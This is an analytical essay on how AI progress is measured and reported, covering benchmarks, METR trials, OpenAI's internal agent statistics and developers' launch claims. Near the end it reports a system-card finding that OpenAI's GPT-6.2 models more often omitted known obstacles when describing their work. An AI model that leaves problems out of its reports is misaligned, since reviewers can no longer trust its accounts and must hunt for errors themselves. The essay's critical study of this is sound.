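METR's November 2026 update included tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 performed "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Meeting the bar may require less than a design the staff would use. Either way, the models could have made real progress without yet designing an evaluation that METR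 wants.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) reports that it had tested Opus 5.5 in September with a similar exercise, a set of conceptual arguments with ratings. Using ratings as an answer key needs care because raters disagree. If two raters' scores typically correlate at 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement, another person's scores would correlate at about 0.63 with the average of four raters, and scores free of individual quirks would reach 0.89. A model at 0.7 would do better than another person but still fall well short of the 0.89 ceiling. Anyone reporting that a model did worse than people therefore has to say whether it was compared with one person or with the average of several.

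The design task needs a human baseline even more. When METR asked maintainers to review repairs that their own projects had already accepted, the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR's researchers might likewise reject many of their colleagues' first drafts. Having the researchers review a mix of human and model designs, without knowing who wrote each one, would show how much of the gap comes from the models. It would also help to give the models the information a new colleague would get, such as a list of METR's existing evaluations and its reasons for wanting more. Without it, a model with good judgement may still do poorly.

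Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished at the time, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

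The original authors knew better than anyone what a good answer would look like, but they had also spent months on their own and might undervalue a different approach. The larger limitation is that there were only two attempts. An agent that produced acceptable research 78% of the time would still fail twice in a row about once in 20 tries, so two rejections don't rule out a success rate that high. The study is better evidence about where the work broke down. Both attempts got through the engineering, which is the part most agent benchmarks measure.

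How easily software can check a task evidently does not determine by itself whether agents succeed at it. *Research acceleration* (2026) gives OpenAI's internal figures for the success rate of its agents working alone: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. That code is fairly easy to test, whereas monitoring a training run takes some judgement about what looks wrong. The tasks may also have differed in length and in how much the agents had to know about OpenAI's systems, which could have affected the success rates.

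Different tests of good sense can give very different results for the same model. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and leads TasteVal, a benchmark of "experimental research taste". Yet Mowshowitz describes it as very intelligent with "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. At Every, a company that tried the model on its own work, none of the staff who used it switched back to it, but several people who use it for mathematics were delighted.

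These are impressions from people who chose to comment, and users had other complaints, such as its writing. But like the METR and Kirgis results, they suggest that solving a well-defined problem is a separate skill from deciding what the problem is. TasteVal's result should count for little against this evidence for now. Mowshowitz notes that the test may mostly measure experimental design and that some of its answers may have leaked.

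Judgement tasks will probably stay harder to track than time horizons. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. Each result needs hours of expert time, the experts' standards may shift from year to year, and a task that takes a month to judge cannot give timely feedback on a model that its developer replaces after two months. Having experts regrade a sample of old work alongside the new would at least reveal a shift in standards.

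### Human failures and moving bars

One good objection from defenders of performance-only testing is that people fail tests of understanding too. Drivers have false beliefs about their cities, students recite definitions they cannot use, and experts misjudge research. If these failures do not show that people lack understanding, it is unfair to conclude from similar failures that models lack it.

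The obvious remedy is to give people the same items. ARC Prize and Mitchell's group both did so, and people do not always do better. With OpenAI's preferred settings, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*.

The potemkin study is more vulnerable to this objection because it assumes that people who can define a concept can nearly always use it. Mancoridis and colleagues concede that one definition may not be enough to show understanding. In their example, a student can state the quadratic formula, but a teacher would want to see it applied a few times before believing the student understands it. They therefore also tried a stricter rule that required a model to classify several cases correctly before it counted as knowing the concept.

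The pattern of failures often matters more to a firm than the failure rate. An employee who cannot apply a rule will usually also explain it badly, so a short conversation reveals the problem. If an agent explains the rule perfectly and then breaks it, the same conversation misleads the firm, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes overall.

The other objection is that the standard changes whenever a model meets it. ARC-AGI has had three versions, and each new one was made in response to progress on the last. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A test designed to be hard for AI will start with low scores whatever models have learned, so a low score at launch is not evidence of how much they lack in general. TNW reports that after Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was not claiming that the model was an artificial general intelligence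 (AGI), and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

ARC Prize argues in its defence that benchmarks must advance along with the models. This is reasonable for a tool for finding remaining weaknesses, and each version did lead to something new, from static puzzles to games that the player has to explore. How long each version lasts is also informative. ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019, and the top score in its 2024 competition, which limited computing, was 55.5%. GPT-6 Astra passed that figure on ARC-AGI-3 within six months, using the standard harness. The comparison is rough because the limits on computing were very different, but a weakness that disappears in months is a poor basis for predicting what agents will be unable to do.

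The objection is stronger against people than against benchmarks. Anyone who said in March 2026 that language models could not learn unexplained games was wrong and should now trust the theory behind that prediction less. If they switch to a harder prediction without admitting that the first one failed, their theory becomes impossible to refute. Similarly, anyone who expected the skill shown in these games to carry over to research should count METR's judgement tasks and the two rejected research results as evidence against that view, though this evidence is more limited.

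Both sides could avoid most of this argument by writing down the test and the passing score before anyone runs the test. For Marcus's unseen film, for example, the organisers would have to agree in advance on the questions, the graders and the score that ordinary viewers reach after one viewing, and choose a film that no developer could have obtained. They would also have to decide beforehand whether the agent may pause the film and take notes, since the human viewers presumably could not.

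## Comparing benchmark results with real work

A carefully prepared test may still measure a task that few firms would pay an agent to do, such as watching a film. Lee notes that workplace tasks are often tied to other tasks and other people. Their goals may change during the work, and sometimes nobody has decided what needs doing. Benchmarks remove most of these complications, so a gain on a benchmark may or may not carry over to real work.

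A gain in benchmark score can carry over to real work even when the score itself does not. Suppose the example agent's predecessor had a 50% time horizon of two hours, meaning it succeeded on half of two-hour benchmark tasks. The new version succeeds on about 65% of them. A firm then gives both versions the same random sample of its own two-hour tasks. If the success rate rises from 30% to 44%, the odds of success have improved by about the same factor as on the benchmark, so the gain has carried over in full although the level has not. If the rate rises only from 30% to 32%, the benchmark is a poor guide to progress on this firm's work.

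Most available evidence does not pass this test. Studies that use fixed tasks and hide who did the work make causes easy to identify, but they leave out much of what Lee describes. Company records include the complications of real work, but users choose which tasks the agent gets.

### Experts comparing finished work

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task might require a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. Tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. Another expert in the same occupation then reads the request and compares a professional's work with a model's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

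The main figure usually reported is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties. When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 47.6% on a subset of 220 tasks. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

This design avoids the main weakness of automatic tests, since a person who knows the job judges the work as a whole. But a score of 83% doesn't mean a firm could use 83% of the results unchecked, because ties count in the model's favour and a narrow loss counts the same as a dangerous mistake. The request also comes with the material needed to carry it out, and the expert who wrote it has already decided what to ask for.

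Longer assignments expose other weaknesses. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the study by Kirgis and colleagues described in the previous section, explains why both of the agents' papers failed. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars for model use and computing. They proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, then quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

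In automatic reviews of their own drafts, the agents found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but they responded by adding caveats to the existing findings instead of changing course. An assignment that takes a few hours and comes with a complete brief would hardly test whether an agent can change course. However, the reviewers knew that the papers were AI-generated, so the record of what the agents did is stronger evidence than the rejections.

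### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which CAIS and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, tests agents on 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. The projects come from fields such as architecture, game development, video production and data analysis. They took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and an average of nearly 29, and the average price was about $630. The agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators then compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

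The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. The best agent at launch, Manus, passed 2.5%, or six projects. Because so few projects passed, the true rate could be anywhere between about 1% and 5%. The figure is also from October 2025, so it is a poor estimate of what agents can do in late 2026.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared about a month apart, and the best scores were 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the index. The index's projects were longer than GDPval's tasks, and many required video, audio or three-dimensional models, whereas GDPval consists mostly of documents, spreadsheets and slides. Neither is a representative sample of all jobs. The index leaves out projects that need repeated contact with the client, which would probably be even harder for agents.

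Progress is also harder to see when scores are very low. If a new model doubled the odds of success on both tests, the GDPval score would rise from 48% to 65%, but the automation rate would rise only from 2.5% to 4.9%. Someone who looked only at percentage points would conclude that the gain had not carried over to paid work. The evaluators could detect smaller improvements by also comparing the work of successive agents directly, including work that no client would accept.

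### METR's trials with software developers

Both of these tests assess whether an agent's work could replace a person's. A randomised trial can measure whether people get more done with the agent. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI than on those where they couldn't.

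At that time, the developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. So an agent could do an hour's work on a benchmark and still slow down people who knew their code well. The result is now out of date. METR says its newer data suggest that more recent models speed developers up materially.

In the raw estimates from METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include a slowdown, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than these estimates, because some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, when they expected AI to help a lot.

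Suppose, for example, that AI saves 40% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and nothing on the rest, and all the tasks are equally long. The average saving is 20%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks on which AI helps from the study, only a third of the remaining tasks benefit, and the measured saving falls to about 13%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because the developer withheld the tasks before the random draw.

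Many developers also now run several agents at once. A developer might finish three one-hour tasks in two hours by working on them in parallel. Each task takes twice as long by the clock, but the developer completes 50% more work per hour. METR therefore considers the old design unreliable and is changing it.

One remedy would be to assign whole weeks instead of single tasks and count the accepted work at the end. Developers who refuse to work for a week without AI might agree to use last year's agent, and that comparison would also be more useful for a claim about progress. The results would be less statistically precise, because each developer works only about 50 weeks a year but completes hundreds of tasks. METR has also explored estimating time savings from records of coding sessions, which is closer to what AI companies now do with their own data.

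### OpenAI's records of its research work

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published an update on how its own researchers use coding agents. Its main measure is how often agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers made these requests in the course of their jobs, so the main objection to benchmarks, that someone chose the tasks because they were easy to score, doesn't apply to these figures. The figures vary widely by kind of work. OpenAI gives those for training runs and inference code, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives those for communication, analysis and infrastructure. The other two come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских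 задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

| Activity | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves finished models | 25% |

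Some of these categories are broader than others, and some may overlap, so the table is better for seeing the spread than for ranking neighbouring rows.

Use of the agents grew faster than their success rate. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the 90th percentile was $23,000. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their busiest, and over a tenth had at least 16. These figures don't measure whether the work was worth doing, since a slow or wasteful agent also raises them.

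OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. The staff clearly value the agents, but the choices were hypothetical. Such judgments can also be wrong, as in METR's first trial, where developers believed AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

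People still supplied most of the ideas. Infobae reports that researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas for both models.

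### How OpenAI estimated success and task length

These tasks had no measured human completion times and no test suite. In its September report, OpenAI said it used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that assesses records of work. For each task, the classifier estimated how long a human would have taken and looked for evidence of how the task had ended. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, as well as chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the November report uses an updated method, so some of these details may have changed.

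Leaving out uncertain cases can make the published success rate too high or too low. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 have no clear outcome. The published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%. If outcomes are hardest to establish on open-ended work, and agents are worst at that work, the published rate will be too high. A company could ask the researchers themselves about a random sample of the uncertain cases.

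The two reports also have different headline measures. The September measure could count a task as successful even if a human had helped the agent. OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. The November figures cover only tasks that agents completed on their own. Combining the two series could therefore make the change in definition look like a change in the agents.

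Even within the November series, improvements in the agents may not explain the whole rise. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks, and doesn't improve at either. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of its tasks and the rest are inference, its average success rate rises from 30% to 47%.

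OpenAI's data give some reason to suspect such a shift. According to its September report, agent use grew in every category of research work between January and August. Technical help and monitoring runs, the two activities with the highest success rates in the table above, were among the categories with notable increases. This evidence is suggestive at best, because OpenAI measured the mix by how much text the agents produced, not by the number of tasks.

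Changes in what researchers delegate could also have made progress look slower than it was. Researchers give harder work to agents they trust more, and OpenAI says that delegation of higher-level and longer tasks has become more common. Grouping tasks by estimated length removes only part of this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. The number of agents a researcher runs can also affect the results. A researcher watching one agent may correct it before it fails, but a researcher running 16 will probably leave most of them alone. Some tasks that would have succeeded with help then fail, while others succeed without it.

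OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty with data it presumably has. It could recalculate October's average using March's mix of activities, which would remove the effect in the monitoring example. Better still, it could save a random sample of requests from March, along with the code at that time, and have the newest agent attempt them. A rise from 23% to 46% on the same requests would be much stronger evidence that the agents had improved.

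### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, uses these records to argue that benchmark charts badly exaggerate what agents can do. In his November post, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment, and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. His earlier *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) gives a sceptical account of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI.

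Naam compares these lengths with benchmark predictions. He estimates a model's 80% horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the horizon doubling about every five points. The estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's, which implies benchmark horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours, respectively.

Those horizons are projections. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 27 times Google's nine. The best models of October are newer, so these ratios probably understate the current gap. But about half of the 33-fold gap depends on the assumption that the relation between the index and the horizon also holds for stronger models.

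Differences in who is timed could explain more of the gap. OpenAI's task lengths may refer to its own experienced researchers, who may be up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR times. If so, a tenfold correction would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold and the 41-fold gap to about fourfold, while a threefold correction would leave gaps of about 11-fold and 14-fold. But OpenAI's September report says only that it estimated the time "a human" would take, and no correction is needed if the classifier's estimates were for an outsider. OpenAI could settle this by timing its own staff and some outside programmers on a few dozen of the tasks.

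Some real requests are also impossible to fulfil. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools, and he says the uncertainty in these adjustments hardly affects his conclusions. However, an 80% horizon is unusually sensitive to such problems. If one in ten of the example agent's tasks is impossible, the agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon then falls from 48 minutes to 22, while its 50% horizon falls from four hours to just over three. If more than one task in five is impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon.

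Evaluators should remove impossible requests when measuring what an agent can do, as they would in designing a good benchmark. To predict how useful the agent will be next week, they should keep those requests and the broken tools, because both will still be there. A fair comparison between an agent and an employee would give both the same vague requests. A good employee would ask what a request meant, but an agent that asked the same question might be marked as failing if the evaluation counts only tasks completed without help.

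Mixing different kinds of work also shortens the 80% horizon. OpenAI's agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks, so their 80% horizon for monitoring is close to the typical length of those tasks. They succeed on only 25% of inference code tasks, so an average over both kinds can reach 80% only when the tasks are so short that the agents rarely fail at either. Random errors in the estimated task lengths have a similar effect, because they group short tasks with long ones, which flattens the success curve. If such errors reduced the example agent's slope from 0.6 to 0.46, its 50% horizon would stay at four hours, but its 80% horizon would fall from 48 minutes to 30.

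OpenAI's four published success rates are enough for a rough check on how much the 80% line matters. The calculation here fits METR's S-shaped curve to the two rates for each month, treating two-to-four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours long and four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7 hours:

| Success rate | Horizon, March | Horizon, October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
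| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The October figure of 16 minutes matches Naam's partly by luck, since his includes an upward adjustment and this one does not. The 80% horizons are far shorter than any task used in the fit, so they depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Still, the exercise shows that the same success rates can support very different headline claims.

At a 50% success rate, the gap between internal work and benchmarks looks smaller. METR's November update reportedly found that recent models could complete tasks about a work week long. If that means 40 hours at 50%, it is about 18 times the internal figure of 2 hours and 13 minutes. Only an implausible combination of errors could explain away a gap that large. Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can take over inside a company, but his factor of 33 is too uncertain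 to convert one into the other.

The rate of growth matters more for the future. If internal horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's do, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend or the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very rapid progress, would predict. The table gives some support for this at 80%, but at 50% the doubling time is five months, which is not much longer than METR's.

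The trends differ because success on long tasks improved much more than a simple shift of the curve would predict, which made the curve flatter, as with Claude Opus 4.5. A firm that needs agents to be right four times out of five should take Naam's slower trend seriously. A firm whose staff check everything would find the trend at 50% more useful. Changes in delegation could have distorted both trends, and Google's chart can't show whether they did because it covers only one period.

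Supporters of rapid progress could reply that agents can speed up research without working alone. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that development at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, with an interval from 1.3 to three times. That estimate is compatible with an unaided 80% horizon of 16 minutes, because a researcher who splits a project into short pieces, runs several agents at once and corrects their mistakes can gain a lot from agents that would fail at the whole project.

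In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania responds to a critic who had told him that exponential growth in METR's horizons and other measures suggested very short timelines. He answers that Naam's comparison shows how misleading graphs of such growth can be. This is a fair reply to anyone who extrapolates directly from a benchmark to the workplace, but Hanania accepts Naam's figures without testing the adjustments or the 80% line.

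### Counting what comes out

Using output statistics avoids the problem of judging individual tasks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If both increases applied to the same developers, each release would involve about twice as much coding activity as before.

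Some of that extra activity may be waste, but not necessarily. Suppose coding makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest is design, review and testing. Making the coding 2.8 times as fast, with everything else unchanged, would raise releases by 30%. The additional code could also have gone into bigger or safer releases, which would not show up in a count of releases. Downloads depend on how many people want a program and hear about it, and may take longer to rise. The study is therefore good evidence against treating lines of code as a measure of value, but weaker evidence about how much value the agents added.

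OpenAI's records are similarly hard to interpret. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and OpenAI notes that this growth coincided with greater use of Codex. But the company's computing power had also grown a lot, and people with more computing power run more experiments. Posts asking for help in one of its main technical support channels fell, and one team stopped holding help sessions. These changes suggest that agents answer questions colleagues used to answer, which fits the 72% success rate on technical questions, but they do not show that research went faster.

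The quality of the resulting models is closer to what an AI company wants from its research. OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. TechRadar points out that the two indexes use different benchmarks. The estimates also cover different periods, so the extra 2.4 points a year are weak evidence of an acceleration.

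Anthropic's acceleration was larger, but its cause is disputed. Naam reports that METR attributed most of it to AI-assisted research by October 2026, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. Their analysis doesn't settle how much of the gain came from AI. Output statistics can't easily separate these causes, because a company that gets better agents usually buys more computing power and hires more people at the same time. A company could separate them with an experiment that gives comparable research teams the same computing budget but different generations of agent, then compares the improvements each team gets into the next model.

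## How commercial interests shape what is measured and reported

Outsiders depend on developers for much of their evidence about AI progress. A developer may be the only one able to run a particular experiment, and it also decides whether anyone else sees the result. Developers have products to sell, and Anthropic also planned to sell shares to the public in November 2026, in what could be the largest such offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A developer can make progress look faster or slower without stating anything false, because it chooses what counts as progress, which number to put in the headline, what to compare it with and how much evidence to release.

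### Progress as economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A lot of money once depended on what the term meant. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Microsoft would then lose its rights to OpenAI's newer technology.

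Developers also use economic value to sell models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, executive Fidji Simo said the company had designed it to "unlock even more economic value for people", according to CiOL's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.2 As Competition With Google's Gemini Intensifies*. GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that OpenAI also claimed the model did this work at over 11 times the speed of experts and less than 1% of their cost.

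This kind of cost covers only the model. If an engineer costs $60 an hour, a four-hour task costs $240 by hand. An attempt by the example agent costs $40, or 17% of that. But the engineer still spends an average of 189 minutes specifying the task, reviewing the result and redoing failures, which costs another $189. The firm pays $229 in total and saves less than 5%.

The economic definition also leaves out work that nobody pays for, such as caring for a relative, and counts some paid work that adds little overall. A legal brief that wins a dispute between two firms is worth a lot to the winner, but mostly at the loser's expense. The definition doesn't separate ability from price either. An agent that writes worse reports than a consultant may still take over much of the consultant's work because it is much cheaper, but this would be little evidence that agents had become more reliable or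 understood more.

OpenAI still has good reasons for this choice. Unlike an exam score, a price is at least evidence that somebody wanted the result. Buyers care about paid work, and few other organisations would pay hundreds of professionals to write and grade realistic tasks. OpenAI also limited its claim of expert-level performance to "well-specified" tasks, an important qualification that is easily lost when others repeat the claim.

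### Hours of work in the headline

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that the Japanese company Rakuten had left the model working on a programming job for seven hours. Four months later, it said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could stay focused for more than 30 hours. METR's estimates for the same models were much shorter:

| Model | Running time in the announcement | METR's 50% time horizon |
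|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 hours | About 1 h 20 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 30 hours | About 2 h, or 2 h 44 min with METR's newer software |

Both columns can be right, because METR counts the hours a task takes a human, while Anthropic counts the hours its model ran in a case the company chose to publish. From one model to the next, the advertised running time more than quadrupled, while METR's time horizon grew by about half.

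If a rival agent took four hours to do the task that the example agent finishes in 40 minutes, its maker could advertise six times as many hours of autonomous work. The Verge reported that one 30-hour run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a chat application of about 11,000 lines, or about six lines a minute. The model can write far faster, so most of the time must have gone into testing, rewriting, waiting or something else. Some of this was probably useful, but a buyer can't tell how much from the number of hours.

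The 30-hour run was also very unusual. In Anthropic's usage records from October 2025, just after the release, fewer than one in a thousand Claude Code runs lasted even 25 minutes without interruption.

Still, Anthropic was describing a real improvement. Earlier agents often lost track of their goal within minutes, and a firm that wants to leave an agent working overnight needs one that stays on task. Measurements in human time can also be misunderstood. Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that many people took METR's first time-horizon study as confirmation that AGI was less than five years away. A running time would be much more informative if the developer also published how many runs it had tried, how many produced acceptable work, and how long a person would have needed.

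### What OpenAI compared at the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* contains the claims below, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds some of the conditions:

| Benchmark | OpenAI's claim | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work in several steps) | Astra is 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost | Astra at "xhigh" effort on 122 tasks, Fable at maximum effort on 113, with partial credit |
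| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific work on a command line) | Astra is 9 points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost | The comparison is with OpenAI's own earlier model |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 (legal assignments) | Astra has more than twice Fable 5.2's pass rate at about a sixth of the cost | Work with a material factual error scores zero |
| GDPval v2 (projects in consulting, finance and design) | Astra is 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra with 22% fewer output tokens | The benchmark is internal to OpenAI |
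| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | Sol is within 0.5 points of Astra at about a fifth of the cost | Both at maximum effort |

The most striking claim is that Astra costs 5% as much as Fable. It compares Astra below its highest setting with Fable at its highest, where extra effort costs a lot and may add little. thezvi calls this graph the most extreme of the set and notes that OpenAI put it first. If Fable cost a quarter as much at the next setting down (an invented figure), Astra's cost would be 20% of Fable's, which is still much lower. The general claim that OpenAI's models are cheaper is better supported than the 5% figure, because thezvi finds that they reach a given score for far less money in most of the graphs.

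The score gap is less certain. The benchmark's leaderboard excluded nine of Fable's tasks because a fallback model had done them. If OpenAI used the same score for GPT-6 Astra as in September, 59.3%, then the new Astra scored 64.5% and Fable 59.0%. Full marks on all nine missing tasks would have raised Fable only to about 62%, so the exclusion does not explain Astra's lead, but chance might. Assuming that scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 40 points, the gap between two models on this many tasks has a standard error of about five points, or somewhat less if the same tasks are hard for both models.

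A ratio of pass rates is hard to interpret without the rates themselves. A rise from 4% to 9% and a rise from 40% to 85% both more than double the pass rate, but only the second would change how a law firm works.

The savings against GPT-6 Astra come partly from OpenAI's price cuts of 20% on input and output tokens and 60% on cached input, which is text the model has already processed. Alone, these cuts would reduce the cost of a task to between 40% and 80% of the old figure, depending on how much of the text was cached. A task must also use fewer tokens to cost less than a third as much. On Artificial Analysis's index of many benchmarks, the cost per task fell from $6.24 to $4.00, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). This 36% saving is about half of what the headline comparisons might lead a buyer to expect.

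When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its token prices were two and a half times those of GPT-5.6 Sol. On the launch page, OpenAI gave the efficiency gains in minutes and tokens, and its main tables showed only scores. OpenAI made cost per task a main selling point in November, when prices had fallen. However, it had no obvious need to avoid reporting costs in September, because Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its index at about 40% of the cost.

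A company's choice of rivals to compare against can also affect how good its new model looks. OpenAI's September tables had columns for Anthropic's and Google's models but none for Meta's. Artificial Analysis, quoted by Willison, found at the time that GPT-6 Astra trailed Meta's newly released Muse Spark 1.3. The tables did include the newest Claude model, Fable 5.1, but left its score for Agents' Last Exam blank. Perhaps nobody had finished running the test, but the blank leaves readers comparing Astra with an older rival.

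Even the choice of which earlier model to use for comparison can mislead readers. GPT-5.2's score of 70.9% on GDPval appeared next to 38.8% for GPT-5, which was four months old. The Decoder described the difference as a jump "in just a month", and CiOL listed it among the improvements over GPT-5.1. It was GPT-5.1 that was a month old, so readers could easily have overestimated the speed of progress fourfold.

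The choice of benchmarks in November is harder to criticise. thezvi lists nine that appear in OpenAI's graphs, most of them about professional, scientific or programming work that OpenAI wants to sell. Humanity's Last Exam, on which GPT-6 Astra had lost to Fable 5.1 in September by 57.2% to 65.0%, is not among them. Neither is the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0, on which it had come first, so OpenAI did not simply drop its defeats. It also included Artificial Analysis's index, where Fable 5.2 leads by 65 to 62. (At Fable's second-highest setting, the two models tie.)

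The larger gap is that the nine graphs give neither a time horizon nor the human time needed to check the work. In the system card, a technical document on safety published with the models, OpenAI reported that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A reviewer who cannot rely on the agent to mention problems has to spend longer looking for them, which could offset some of the savings on tokens.

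### Private tests and paid benchmarks

Developers often see their scores before the public does and can test again before publishing. A well-known example comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

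Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and chance alone gave each measured rating a standard deviation of 10 points. The best rating would then be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also found that large companies received far more of the data from visitors' votes. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30%. A company with more of this data can train its models to suit visitors' tastes.

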